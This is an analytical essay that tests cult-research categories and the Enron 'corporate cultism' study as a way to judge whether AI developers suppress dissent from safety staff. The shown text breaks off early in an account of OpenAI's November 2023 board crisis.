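# Coercive control in high-demand groups and the suppression of safety dissent at AI developers

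## What Enroth and the Lawlesses describe, and how to test it on a firm

A high-demand group asks for unusual commitment and regulates much of its members' conduct, belief or time. Monasteries fit that description, as do some political movements, army units and young companies, so the term is not an accusation. Sociologists, counsellors and former members have tried for decades to distinguish strict groups from those that harm their members. Much of their writing is about how members stop questioning decisions they privately doubt.

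Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the risks of their AI systems. Some of these people have resigned or lost their jobs after disagreements, or have said that their employer limited what they could publish. The companies dispute parts of those accounts. Research on cults is more useful here than the label "cult", which critics sometimes apply to such companies but which explains very little. The research makes fairly exact claims about how a group silences its members, and anyone can check those claims against a firm's records. The management scholar Dennis Tourish studied the failed energy company Enron in this way and called what he found corporate cultism.

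The categories come from two Christian books. *Churches That Abuse* (1992), by Ronald Enroth, a sociologist at Westmont College in California, collects case histories from congregations that mostly taught conventional doctrine but, according to former members, seriously harmed them. *The Drift into Deception* (1995), by Agnes and John Lawless, lists eight warning signs.

### Coercive control

The concept of coercive control, which links these churches to other settings, comes from research on domestic abuse. In *Coercive Control* (2007), the sociologist Evan Stark objected that police and courts looked at partner violence one assault at a time. In many of the relationships he described, serious injury was rare, but over months or years the abuser had made threats, monitored calls and spending, cut his partner off from friends, and set rules about small things such as dress or housework. Stark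 argued that the main harm was the loss of liberty, and that a court would miss it because each act looked trivial alone. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in intimate and family relationships a crime in 2015.

Coercive control is a lasting pattern of domination through fear, dependence, surveillance and isolation. Fear discourages people from disobeying, and dependence makes it hard for them to leave. Surveillance makes disobedience likely to be discovered, while isolation removes people who might have offered a second opinion. A single shouted meeting, dismissal or harsh contract clause may be abusive, but coercive control requires a series of connected acts.

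Counsellors have applied the idea to groups. One who works with the families of cult members told Christianity Today that most people in the field now define a cult by whether it controls, coerces or abuses people's rights and freedoms, whatever its doctrine. The counsellor recommended domestic abuse as a comparison. The safeguarding guidance in the Church of England's *Spiritual Abuse* is narrower and treats the religious setting as central. It describes an abuser who misuses scripture, claims a divine position and threatens spiritual consequences, so that a member who disagrees may fear losing heaven.

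That narrower view makes any comparison with a firm difficult. A manager can't threaten an engineer with damnation, and the engineer has her own bank account and friends outside work. Any control a company has must work through pay, reputation, friendships at work and belief in the company's purpose.

### Enroth's categories, with the documents behind them

Most readers know Enroth's argument as a list of five categories, which are the titles of his chapters 4 to 8: authority and power, manipulation and control, elitism and persecution, life-style and experience, and dissent and discipline. The short definitions that usually accompany them, including the phrase about suppressing "any kind of internal challenge", are a later paraphrase. The book's jacket names ten traits, including the denunciation of other churches and a painful exit process. Nine fit fairly well under the five headings.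 The painful exit does not, because Enroth covers it separately in chapter 9. The popular summary leaves that chapter out, although it is the most important one for a comparison with employers.

The chapters, which the website Apologetics Index hosts with Enroth's permission, are more specific than the summary. In *Authority and Power*, a woman who spent fourteen years in the Church of Bible Understanding says its founder, Stewart Traill, accepted criticism only from people he judged to have a "right spirit". He also complained at meetings that nobody ever told him what they thought of him. The church had a board of directors, on which she sat for a time, and Traill had people with no financial experience handle the money. This is unaccountable authority, meaning leadership that no one inside the group can question, correct or remove in practice, even where a channel for complaints exists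 on paper.

A loyalty test is a demand to show allegiance where refusing brings a penalty. In the plainest example in *Manipulation and Control*, Samuel Lee, leader of the University Bible Fellowship, a campus movement from Korea, told a missionary to give his new car to another member. Lee called off the transfer only when the recipient was about to drive away. At Set Free Christian Fellowship in California, a mother asked why her daughter had to leave college and her job before her wedding. The pastor, Phil Aguilar, said the church wanted to see how obedient she would be. Both demands served only to measure compliance, which distinguishes a loyalty test from an ordinary instruction.

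In *Elitism and Persecution*, Enroth lists names that groups gave themselves, such as "God's Green Berets", and shows how believing that God has chosen their group changes the way members interpret criticism. They expect the devil to attack a special group, so they take attacks as confirmation that theirs is special. Jerry Jones, a critic of the Boston Movement (a network of churches run from Boston), reported that its leaders responded to questions about their teaching by looking for sin in the questioner's life.

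The seventh chapter of *Churches that Abuse* is about rigid rules for daily life. In the No-Name Fellowship, a group of mostly young and well-educated people in Illinois, leaders had to approve holidays and rented houses, and they tried to make thirty-five housewives clean, decorate and dress alike. Many rules were never written down or spoken, so members learned them by being disciplined for breaking them.

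The best evidence on dissent is a memo about "Undermining the Pastor" that Don Barnett, pastor of Community Chapel in Seattle, wrote to his elders and their wives in 1984. Enroth prints part of it in *Dissent and Discipline*. Some elders had been telling others in private that Barnett had given wrong advice and that the church had made mistakes about revelations. Barnett called this the devil's business. He also argued, as an employer might, that those who represent the church "have no business undermining the very church and pastor they represent", because he had hired them.

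Half of that memo is ordinary management, since a company may fairly ask its representatives not to criticize it in public. But Barnett's elders had spoken privately about whether he had been right. Another elder told Barnett directly that the church was involved in sin, and by the elder's own account that ended his time as an elder. Penalizing both private discussion and direct criticism is suppression of internal challenge in the full sense.

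The chapter that the summary omits, *Exit and Adjustment*, contains two more documents. A fundamentalist group in California gave its members written instructions for leaving. They had to pray about it alone for three months, submit it to the leaders for another one to three months, tell nobody but a husband or wife, and accept the leaders' decision. Community Chapel used its Sunday bulletin to name people it had expelled, and asked members to "politely hang up as quickly as possible" if any of them called. Exit cost, meaning what a person loses by leaving, could include money as well as friends. When Paul and MaryAnn Hasting left a group called River of Life, they no longer had their house, jobs or retirement savings, and they were almost eight thousand dollars in debt. A recent checklist for people who have left such groups, the Lalich Center's *Major Areas of Post-Cult Adjustment* (2025),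 includes a subtler loss, the emptiness of no longer being a "world saver" with a mission. This loss doesn't depend on religious belief, so it probably also applies at a company whose staff believe that their work will help decide how a dangerous technology turns out.

The paraphrase mostly holds up, but it exaggerates in one respect, because even the very harsh No-Name Fellowship tolerated some dissent that didn't threaten it. Tom Murray, a former member, remembered disagreement coming up rather often in meetings, where someone would settle it from scripture. His wife Pam remembered learning that objections were a waste of time. Enroth suspects that Tom's milder view reflected his standing as a man, so how much dissent a member noticed may have depended on rank.

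The leader of that fellowship took part in beating a ten-year-old diabetic boy, who died of the beating and of medical neglect. Nothing like this is at issue at an AI company, and the comparison covers only the methods of silencing people.

### What the Lawlesses add

The eight marks are charisma and pride, anger and intimidation, greed and fraud, immorality, an enslaving authoritarian structure, exclusivity, a demand for loyalty and honour, and new revelation. The list circulates as headings without the Lawlesses' definitions or cases, so it can only be used to compare labels. The Wartburg Watch, a blog, repeats it from an encyclopedia article rather than from the book.

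Half of the Lawlesses' headings repeat Enroth's. Their authoritarian structure is his authority and power, intimidation and the demand for loyalty both belong to his manipulation and control, and exclusivity is his elitism. New revelation is not one of Enroth's headings, but it appears in many of his cases. The No-Name Fellowship's rules, for example, came from what its leader said the Holy Spirit had shown him. The Lawlesses' additions concern the leader's character, namely charisma and pride, greed and fraud, and immorality. These traits may be warning signs for a prospective member, but they are weak evidence that a group suppresses dissent, because leaders with or without them can punish disagreement or allow it. The Lawlesses also have no heading for rules of daily life, the discipline of dissenters or the difficulty of leaving. Enroth's scheme is therefore more useful for studying a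 firm, with one addition from the Lawlesses, the claim to special knowledge that outsiders cannot check. This claim takes a secular form when executives answer critics by saying that outsiders have not seen what the company has seen.

### How doubt becomes invisible

The categories look like a list of separate vices. Read together, the case histories describe a sequence.

The suppression of dissent begins when a group punishes members for speaking up. At River of Life, the leader held "truth sessions" in which the group screamed at one member. Paul Hasting said that anyone who did not join in had failed to support the group, so people who felt sorry for the victim shouted too. A former member of the Community of Jesus in Massachusetts, whom Enroth calls Don, said that ridiculing one person "effectively shut up everybody else." Punishing one member deters those who watch, and members who join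 in despite their sympathy look to the others like believers.

Someone who cannot speak up can still leave, unless leaving has also come to carry a heavy penalty. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses voice and exit. When the penalties for both are too high, the doubter stays and says nothing.

A member who doubted the leaders had reason to keep quiet even with friends. In the groups that Enroth's source Jerry MacDonald studied, doubting the leaders was one sin and telling someone else was another, because it planted "seeds of doubt". Community Chapel's bulletin urged members to report friends who were making serious mistakes, so a friend who heard the doubt might report it.

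Each doubter sees agreement around him and can't tell whether it is real or silence like his own, so he takes it as evidence against his own judgment. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Pam Murray convinced herself that she "was the one that was always wrong." Enroth reports that former members often asked him whether they were the only ones.

Suppose a group has ten members, and seven of them privately think the leader is mistaken. Each of the seven will say so only after two others have, so nobody speaks and all ten appear loyal. Then two former members publish their stories. If the seven count these as the two voices they were waiting for, they all speak at once, even though none of them has changed his mind.

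This would explain why leaders feared the press. The founders of the Community of Jesus told members not to read a critical article in *Boston* magazine. Some read it anyway, and Don thought it laid some of the groundwork for later questioning. It would also explain why some groups collapsed suddenly. The Shepherd's Training Center, a commune in the Los Angeles area, shrank to little more than its leader's family within about a month, once a few people had left and begun talking to the others. But a collapse doesn't prove that members had hidden doubts, because some of those who left may have believed sincerely until a former friend told them facts they had never heard.

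### The dispute over former members as witnesses

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who left, and a reviewer in Christianity Today wondered whether victims were the most reliable source for an objective account. Enroth had predicted in his *Preface* that every group in the book would blame "a few disgruntled former members". The prediction came true, but it proves less than he seems to have thought. A leader would answer that way whether he had bullied his members or former members had slandered him, so the answer isn't evidence for either side.

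The argument peaked in 1994 over Jesus People USA, a Christian community in Chicago that published the magazine *Cornerstone*. Enroth had discussed the community in a sequel, *Recovering From Churches That Abuse*. *Cornerstone* published more than fifteen pages criticizing him before its writers had read the book. They objected that he relied on anonymous people whose charges nobody could check, that he had never accepted an invitation to visit, and that the conduct he described contradicted the community's written policies. William Backus, a psychologist who wrote for the magazine, said that nobody can defend himself against the charge that his words made someone feel terrible. The scholar Ruth Tucker told Enroth in a letter that people easily exaggerate when they think someone has wronged them.

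*Cornerstone* declined to print Enroth's answer in full. It was published instead by Wellspring, a treatment centre for former members of such groups, which was hardly neutral because its director had once belonged to a group that Enroth criticised. In *Reply to Cornerstone Magazine*, Enroth (1996) defended confidentiality as standard practice in social research. He said that he had agreed to visit, in January 1994 and in front of his publisher, but had put the trip on hold after the community spread false statements about him and broke confidences. He answered the point about written policies by distinguishing, as sociologists do, between ideal culture and real culture. He argued that no church endorses public humiliation in its bulletin, so the absence of a written policy shows nothing about what happens in practice.

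Two of Enroth's points deserve more weight than the rest. He asked the community for the names of people who had left on good terms and offered them space in the book, but he received no names. He also persuaded several of his informants to speak to an official of the community's parent denomination, who had complained about secrecy. Seven months later, the official had called none of them. Both claims come from Enroth, who was a party to the quarrel, but the other side could have disproved them with a list or a telephone record.

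Enroth's weakest argument was an analogy to spousal abuse, which he said a researcher can learn a great deal about by interviewing fifty or sixty abused women without giving their husbands equal time. That is true once somebody has established that the women were abused, but in Chicago people disputed whether abuse had occurred. Interviews with unhappy former members also can't show how common an experience is. Enroth partly conceded this, writing that the leaders had hurt "some" members and that most of the people he interviewed also reported real benefits from their years there.

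His first book already contained the better answer to his critics, which is the leaders' own words in Barnett's memo, the bulletins and the exit instructions. These documents mean the same thing whether or not the former members bear a grudge. Outsiders sometimes checked the testimony as well. The Synod of the Northeast, a Presbyterian body, looked into the Community of Jesus and reported in 1987 some evidence that individuals had used its disciplines "in less than helpful ways". It also remarked on the community's authoritarian nature. These findings support the direction of the former members' accounts but are much milder.

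The same cautions apply to people who have left an AI company. A former employee can reliably report what she saw, what a manager told her and what she signed, but less reliably why an executive acted or how most of her colleagues felt. Her account is more credible when people who left at other times independently tell the same story, or when telling it costs her money. It is less credible if she now works for a competitor or is suing the company. The employer's witnesses have interests too, since current staff often own shares. Every claim about a firm also needs a date, because a company can change its contracts quickly. Apologetics Index's *Important Notice / Disclaimer* gives a similar warning about Enroth's groups, several of which no longer exist and others of which have changed.

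Firms are much easier to study than churches in one respect, because they produce contracts, emails, board minutes and court filings. A written policy against retaliation proves little, since it is ideal culture in Enroth's sense. A signed contract proves more, because a clause that binds people who leave is itself part of how the company treats them.

### Six tests and four grades

Enroth's categories turn into six tests, with the exit chapter restored. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have to face the same ones.

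| Test | What counts for control | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | No one inside can correct or remove the leader in practice; those who try lose their positions | A board or other body has overruled the leader on something important, and the decision stood |
| Loyalty | Leaders demand a show of allegiance that the work does not require, at a cost to those who refuse | The demand is an ordinary duty such as protecting trade secrets, or people refuse it without harm |
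| Outside criticism | Leaders attack critics' motives, or discourage staff from reading or talking to them | The company answers on the substance, corrects errors and lets outsiders publish unwelcome findings |
| Conformity | Pressure reaches into belief, friendship or private life | Staff disagree openly about the company's central purpose and keep their standing |
| Penalties for challenge | Dismissal, demotion or exclusion follows a challenge, and comparable conduct by others goes unpunished | Challengers keep their posts or change the decision, or records show a separate reason for the penalty |
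| Exit cost | People who leave lose earned money, reputation or the right to speak | They keep what they earned, speak freely and find work in the field |

Several of these are easy to misapply. The relevant evidence of accountability is an occasion when the leader wanted one thing and had to accept another. Having a board does not establish accountability. Traill had one, and Enroth warns in *Discernment and Response* that a board of elders often turns out to be "a faithful inner circle of clones".

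A company's refusal to examine a critical report suggests a persecution complex. Calling the report false is not enough, since it may be false. When a newspaper investigated Set Free, a television host assured the group's pastor that the article was untrue and said in the same sentence that she had never read it. At an AI developer, a similar refusal may show in the treatment of outside evaluators, independent bodies such as METR that the developer lets examine its models or incidents. A company that admits evaluators but restricts what they may publish gives evidence both for and against a persecution complex.

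Conformity is probably the weakest of the six for a firm. Companies hire people who already share their aims, so staff may have agreed with each other before they joined. The evidence is thin even for churches. Enroth relies on Flavil Yeakley, whose team found that the personality scores of members of the Boston Church of Christ were converging on a single type. Yeakley found the same pattern in six manipulative sects but not in five mainline denominations. He asked people to fill in the questionnaire as they were now, as they would have answered five years earlier, and as they expected to answer five years later. Because he did not follow anyone over time, the results may show only what members hoped to become.

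Penalties are hard to attribute to dissent, because a dismissal that follows a complaint may have another cause. Most jobs in the United States are at-will, so either side can end them at any time for any lawful reason, and an employer need not record why it acted. The Murrays' differing memories are a reason for caution here too, because a company can welcome argument about small things and punish argument about the decisions its leaders care about.

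The exit test concerns what an organisation adds to deter or punish departure. Ordinary losses from leaving a good job, such as the salary, are not evidence of control. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise the company, is an added deterrent. A threat to vested equity, the shares or units an employee has already earned, is a more severe one. Employees can at least call on labour and whistleblower law, which gives ordinary church members almost no help.

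A company that fails one of the six tests has a problem with that one practice. A finding of coercive control requires failures on several tests, and those failures must be connected and last over time, so the results do not add up to a score. The finding does not require malice, and Enroth thought that most abusive leaders did not mean to hurt anyone.

Each finding also needs a grade for its evidence. A finding is documented if a contract, message, court record or the company's own admission shows it. It is alleged if people report it but no record settles the matter, and the company's denial then belongs beside the report. It is contradicted if equally good or better evidence points the other way, and a bare denial is not enough. It is absent if nobody has reported it. In Enroth's first book, Barnett's instruction to hang up on expelled members is documented, while the reports of physical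 abuse at the Community of Jesus are alleged.

Each claim gets its own grade. A dismissal can be documented while the reason for it is only alleged, and most disputes about safety staff are about the reason. Failing to find a practice is some evidence that it is absent if former employees are free to talk, but very little if a contract forbids them to criticise the company.

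## Enron: the cult model applied to a company

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after its executives had hidden large losses from investors. By some measures of turnover it had been the seventh largest company in the United States. Staff in several departments knew roughly how the accounting worked, but few objected. Tourish and Vatcha (2005), in *Charismatic leadership and corporate cultism at Enron*, tried to explain this with a model of cults. *The Economist* had already compared Enron to an evangelical cult in June 2000, when most of the business press still admired the company.

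The model came from a criticism of management theory. In 1978 James MacGregor Burns had distinguished leaders who bargain with their followers from "transformational" leaders, who change what their followers want. Business schools adopted transformational leadership as an ideal. Tourish and Pinnington (2002), in *Transformational leadership, corporate cultism and the spirituality paradigm*, pointed out that this ideal closely resembled descriptions of cult leaders. They asked who would check that the new goals served the followers, and warned that a leader who punishes disagreement will mistake the resulting silence for assent. They used "corporate cultism" to mean this style of leadership in a business and the conformity it produces.

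### Four ingredients

Tourish and Vatcha looked for four things at Enron, starting with charismatic leadership. Jeffrey Skilling ran the company under its chairman, Kenneth Lay, and was known there as Darth Vader. He dressed as the character at company gatherings and called his traders Storm Troopers. Enron paid $7.1 million for Lay's penthouse, and Tourish and Vatcha think such luxury showed employees what they might have one day if they conformed. Outsiders also added a good deal to the leaders' charisma. Harvard Business School's faculty wrote eleven case studies of Enron, all favourable.

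The next ingredient is a totalistic vision, one that claims to explain everything and leaves no room for doubt. Enron announced on a banner at its entrance that it would go from being the world's leading energy company to the world's leading company. In its annual report for 2000, it forecast that the broadband market would grow from $17 billion to $1.4 trillion within five years, which would have required the market to more than double every year. Some employees worked eighty hours a week. According to a memoir by the journalist Mimi Swartz and the former Enron executive Sherron Watkins, Skilling preferred to hire very young people, partly because they didn't question authority once they had joined him.

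Tourish and Vatcha use "individual attention" to mean flattery and pressure that together work like a religious conversion. Candidates came to Houston for a "Super Saturday" of eight fifty-minute interviews with one ten-minute break. Those who got through constantly heard that they were the brightest people in the world, and luxury car dealers brought cars to the office at bonus time. Psychologists have found that people value a group more if they suffered to get into it, and someone who acts enthusiastic for long enough may become enthusiastic. This is the weakest part of the study, because one of the books it relies on compares Enron's demands to those of a top law firm, and nobody measured what recruits believed before and after they joined. Tourish and Vatcha claim only that something like conversion was likely.

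The last ingredient is a common culture that punishes dissent. Enron employees said "come to shore" when they meant "agree", and called anyone who used the wrong word a loser. Brian Cruver, another memoirist, arrived one day in a green shirt when a dozen men around him wore identical blue ones, and nobody laughed when he joked about it. Similar dress is weak evidence of a cult, since bankers dress alike too, though Tourish and Vatcha find the parallel with Hare Krishna dress "inescapable". They have better evidence in a 1995 staff survey, in which many employees were uncomfortable about "telling it like it is at Enron". Hindsight cannot have coloured the answers, because the collapse came six years later. A former senior manager also told Cruver of an unwritten rule against bringing bad news, although Enron's 64-page ethics booklet listed communication as one of four core values.

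### Rank and yank

In this account, Enron punished employees mainly through its appraisal system, which they called "rank and yank". *Rank And Fire* (Greenwald, 2001) described the system in *Time* magazine six months before the bankruptcy, when Enron was still proud of it.

Twice a year, each employee could submit a self-assessment and choose up to seven colleagues or clients to write evaluations. Anyone else in the company could also submit one. As many as 25 managers then met in a windowless room for up to two days, with the rankings projected on a wall. They argued over employees and moved them up or down to fit fixed shares: 5 per cent "superior", 30 per cent "excellent", 30 per cent "strong", 20 per cent "satisfactory" and 15 per cent "needs improvement". People in the bottom group got no bonus. Each had to draw up an improvement plan with a supervisor and had six months to carry it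 out, after which the company offered severance pay and dismissed them.

Enron had about 18,000 employees and reviewed them every six months, so a 15 per cent quota put 2,700 people in the bottom group each time. If selection had been random, an employee would have had a 48 per cent chance of landing there at least once in two years. It wasn't random, but the quota gave competent people reason to worry too. Tourish and Vatcha go further and say that recovery was almost impossible, because another 15 per cent had to fail six months later. The quota alone doesn't imply that, since under random selection 85 per cent of the people in the bottom group would escape it at the next review. Their claim needs a further assumption, for example that managers would not defend someone who already had a bad mark. They do report that people in the bottom group tended to leave quickly. In that case, the next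 2,700 had to come largely from employees whom managers had just rated satisfactory or better.

The review system had no rule penalising criticism, but the outcome depended on "who is in the room fighting for you", as a worker who had lost his job told Greenwald. A critic needed a manager willing to use influence to defend her, and the other reviewers might include people whose deals she had questioned. Somebody had to be rated badly, so her colleagues gained if she was. Watkins later told Congress that the reviews counted only the last six months' work, so older successes did not protect a critic, and she could expect little credit for warning about losses that would appear two years later.

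Steve Kean, an executive vice president at Enron, told Greenwald that the system was less subjective than ordinary appraisal because no single supervisor decided anyone's fate. The defence was reasonable, since shared decisions would have helped an employee with a vindictive boss, but they would have helped her much less if she had criticised something many of the managers in the room were profiting from.

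Enron's ranking system and its quotas are documented, but managers' use of them against critics is only alleged. Tourish and Vatcha quote a book by Peter Fusaro and Ross Miller, who thought the system made it easy to reward blind loyalty and suppress dissent. However, Tourish and Vatcha name nobody whose rating fell after a complaint.

### Sherron Watkins's warning

Watkins, an accountant by training, went to work for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, in June 2001. Within about a month she had found that Enron was insuring some of its investments against losses through entities called Raptors, which were owned by a partnership that Fastow ran. The Raptors had little to pay with except Enron's own shares, so Enron was not really insured. By then they owed Enron more than $700 million.

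Watkins described what she did next in sworn testimony, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published in *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). She did not go to Skilling or Fastow, because she thought it would be a "job terminating move" and would achieve nothing. Skilling resigned on 14 August, and within a day she had written anonymously to Lay. At a staff meeting that week, Lay invited anyone troubled to come forward. She did, and met him on 22 August for just over half an hour. He winced when he read her quotation from a manager who had called Enron a crooked company, and he promised to investigate.

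Enron gave the investigation to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had approved many of the deals. Watkins had asked for a different firm for that reason. The firm's outline, which is in the hearing record, shows that it was not to second-guess the accounting or analyse the transactions in detail. The firm also asked Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to re-examine its own work. The lawyers concluded that the deals looked bad but that the accounting was appropriate. They told Watkins so on 16 October, the day Enron announced a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Enron filed for bankruptcy within seven weeks. The public learned of her letter only in January, when congressional investigators found it among thousands of documents (PBS, 2002).

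Watkins faced milder personal consequences than people often suppose. Executives allegedly wanted to dismiss her, but they never did. Cindy Olson, the head of human resources, told her that Fastow wanted to fire her and seize her computer. Olson let Watkins copy her files first and, after Watkins had asked Lay for a transfer, moved her into human resources. Tourish and Vatcha, citing articles that Watkins published in 2003, add that Lay contacted the company's lawyers within days to ask about grounds for dismissing her. In February 2002, however, she had told Congress that Lay "didn't shoot the messenger", and she was still on the payroll. The documented narrow terms of the inquiry did more to defeat her warning than any penalty, an example of how procedure can suppress internal challenge even when everyone remains polite.

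Watkins also named several people in her testimony who had spoken up, although Tourish and Vatcha write that critical voices were almost wholly absent from the company's internal discussions. Cliff Baxter, a senior executive, had complained to Skilling repeatedly about deals with Fastow's partnership. Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, told her that he had given Skilling an ultimatum about the deals and that Skilling soon asked him to move to another part of the company. Skilling said they had discussed only McMahon's pay. At least a dozen employees wrote about their accounting worries in a staff survey around the beginning of September. When Ray Bowen, an executive, complained, Fastow gave him "a high decibel grilling", as McMahon put it, and afterwards people avoided the subject even at the water cooler.

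Bowen's case fits the model well, because punishing one person frightened the rest. But many others at Enron do not seem to have been hiding doubts. Watkins said that most people who knew about the Raptors assumed some accounting rule allowed them, and that they explained the losses to her "with no concern in their voice". One of Enron's lawyers asked how she could be right, when Andersen and Vinson & Elkins would not risk their firms by giving bad advice. Such trust in professionals is common in companies nobody would compare to a cult. Richard Buy, the chief risk officer, fits neither description. When Watkins offered to fax him her memos, he said he would rather not see them.

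### What the study cannot show

Tourish and Vatcha drew on published memoirs, chiefly those of Cruver and Watkins, along with press reports and academic commentary, and sorted the material under the four ingredients. They conducted no interviews. They acknowledge that memoirs show what events meant to the writers rather than a single objective truth, and that Enron is too complex for one explanation. They find it somewhat reassuring that Cruver and Watkins agree, but both published after the bankruptcy, for readers who wanted to know what had been wrong with the company.

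A larger problem is that they chose a company already known to have failed and compared it with no other. If half of all ambitious companies have theatrical bosses, huge goals and exhausting interviews, then these traits don't explain why people at Enron stayed silent. It would be more useful to compare Enron with a company that had the same culture but honest accounts. Before the collapse, observers counted many of the same traits as strengths. In the ranking of admired companies that Greenwald cites, *Fortune* put Enron first for innovation and second for attracting and keeping talent.

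Tourish and Vatcha concede one difference between Enron and a cult. Cult members usually give the group their money, while Enron paid its people very well. They reply that most employees eventually lost their retirement savings and got $4,000 in severance pay. But those losses resulted from the collapse, so they can't explain how the company controlled people beforehand. The high pay is better evidence for their case than they acknowledge, because it gave employees something to lose.

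### Coercive persuasion

Neither pay nor fear would explain sincere belief. A later article, *Manufacturing Conformity* (Tourish, Collinson and Barker, 2009), addresses such belief by distinguishing coercive power from coercive persuasion. A boss who tells an employee to come on time or be sacked is using coercive power. Coercive persuasion leads the employee to adopt the organisation's beliefs as her own, so she polices herself and needs little supervision.

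The idea comes from the psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied American prisoners of the Chinese during the Korean War to explain why some adopted their captors' beliefs. Tourish and colleagues list nine of the techniques he found and give each a counterpart in business. The prisoners did not know when they would be released, which made them anxious to belong, and employees may feel a similar anxiety during layoffs. The captors mixed new prisoners with others who had already converted, much as companies assign mentors. They rewarded the whole group or nobody, so the prisoners put pressure on each other, and team bonuses can do the same. The remaining techniques were constant repetition of the message, written confessions, quick rewards for conformity, control over outside news, exhaustion, and emotional support from converted prisoners.

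Confession is the most persuasive parallel. Prisoners had to describe their own past conduct as wrong, and their captors treated any problem with the doctrine as a fault in the prisoner. An employee near the bottom of a forced ranking has to admit weaknesses and agree to a plan to correct them, with little discussion of what might be wrong with the company. Enron's improvement plans followed this pattern, at least in form.

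The parallel fails on captivity, because Schein's explanation started from people who could not leave and had nothing to do but learn. Tourish and colleagues acknowledge that corporations are not prison camps, that employees go home in the evening, and that workers resist even in closely monitored call centres. They also note that the techniques Schein described worked only on some people, depending on temperament and on whether the ideology already appealed to them. In a company, something other than confinement has to keep employees in place, and the article does not establish how strong it must be before persuasion becomes coercion.

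Several of the counterparts are also harmless in most companies. Mentoring, for example, usually helps people learn a job. Tourish and colleagues accept that it may be entirely benign and that every organisation needs some shared norms. They worry about norms that cover everything and forbid critical discussion. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but it means the nine techniques cannot identify a coercive firm without evidence of what happens to people who disagree.

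### Demanding firms that did well

Many successful companies had the practices that look sinister at Enron. According to Greenwald, about 20 per cent of American companies, including Ford and Microsoft, used forced rankings in 2001. Sun Microsystems placed 10 per cent of its staff in the lowest of three groups. The management magazine strategy+business reports that the bottom 10 per cent of staff at General Electric were supposed to leave each year. Its chief executive, Jack Welch, recommended the practice to shareholders and in a book, and argued that it was also good for the people who left, because they had been failing where they were.

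A fifth of companies use forced ranking, so the practice cannot explain why Enron hid its losses. That doesn't make it a good idea. In Fortune's *Microsoft, GE, and the futility of ranking employees* (2013), the consultant Bob Rogers said that it "does far more harm than good". By 2001, former and current employees had sued Ford, Microsoft and Conoco, claiming that rankings favoured some groups over others.

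Tourish and Vatcha would probably answer that the combination matters, and that the spread of such methods is alarming. They expected more cases like Enron. The combination may well matter, but nobody has counted how many companies had all four elements and leaders who still heard bad news in time. On the present evidence, a forced ranking gives leaders an easy way to punish critics, and the damage depends on whether those leaders have something to hide. Fastow had a great deal to hide, because he was personally profiting from the deals that Watkins questioned.

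### Pay in place of damnation

At a company like Enron, pay and promotion can control employees as a pastor's threats control followers, even employees who have no faith in the leader. A bad rating costs an employee her bonus whatever she thinks of the company, and a promotion can persuade someone who privately finds the corporate vision absurd to stay silent.

Control through appraisal also leaves less evidence than Don Barnett's memo to his elders did. An Enron manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could argue for a lower rating on grounds of performance, and it would hardly stand out in a system that required 2,700 low ratings twice a year. Investigators who look for an explicit ban on dissent in a company will therefore often find none. Comparing a critic's ratings, bonuses and duties before and after she spoke up with those of colleagues who did similar work and kept quiet is more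 useful.

When employees keep their savings in company stock, they also face pressure from colleagues to stay quiet, because an honest warning can cost all of them money, including those who agree with it. Watkins told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that most people did not want to rock the boat because the pay was good and the stock had done well. She never went to the regulator, partly because she feared that 20,000 employees would blame her for the company's collapse.

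Money stops working as a means of control when another employer offers as much. A trader with an equally good offer elsewhere can soon forget her performance rating, whereas a former church member may fear hell for years. Pay and performance ratings therefore control employees most when their job is far better than any alternative, or when the employer can still take away something they have already earned.

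## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and its dissolved safety teams

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later they agreed to take him back, because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Many employees were about to sell shares whose price depended on his return, so money may have influenced them much as it influenced people at Enron. The crisis is an unusually good test of unaccountable authority, because the people with the legal power to remove a leader tried to use it.

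### The board's case against Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and when it set up a business to raise capital, the charity's board kept control of both. Most directors were independent and held no shares, as OpenAI (2023) stressed when it announced the dismissal. The four who removed Altman were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chairman. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it hard to supervise him, and gave no examples.

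Toner later gave some examples. As Fortune (2024) reported, she told an interviewer that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had sometimes lied to them outright. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more serious example in a *New Yorker* investigation, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. According to their report, Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had let people in India use an early ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety check. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard of it only when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting. A chief executive can therefore weaken directors' oversight by withholding information, even if their legal powers remain intact.

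The directors had also quarrelled about an article Toner published in October 2023. It criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic, and that month Altman tried to have her removed from the board, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). This looks like an attempt to punish a critic, though few chief executives would welcome a director who publicly favoured a rival. Sutskever, who soon voted with Toner, thought at the time that the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her.

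He said so under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also describes a 52-page memo he wrote for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo before the dismissal. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". If he judged his colleagues correctly, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout that year but could not have used it in practice, rather like the church boards that Enroth called an inner circle of clones.

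Sutskever's evidence was weaker than the length of the memo suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He believed what she told him and said it hadn't occurred to him to check it with the other people he named. He also had a grievance, because OpenAI had reduced his responsibilities in October. He later said that the process was rushed, that the directors were inexperienced, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

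### More than 700 signatures

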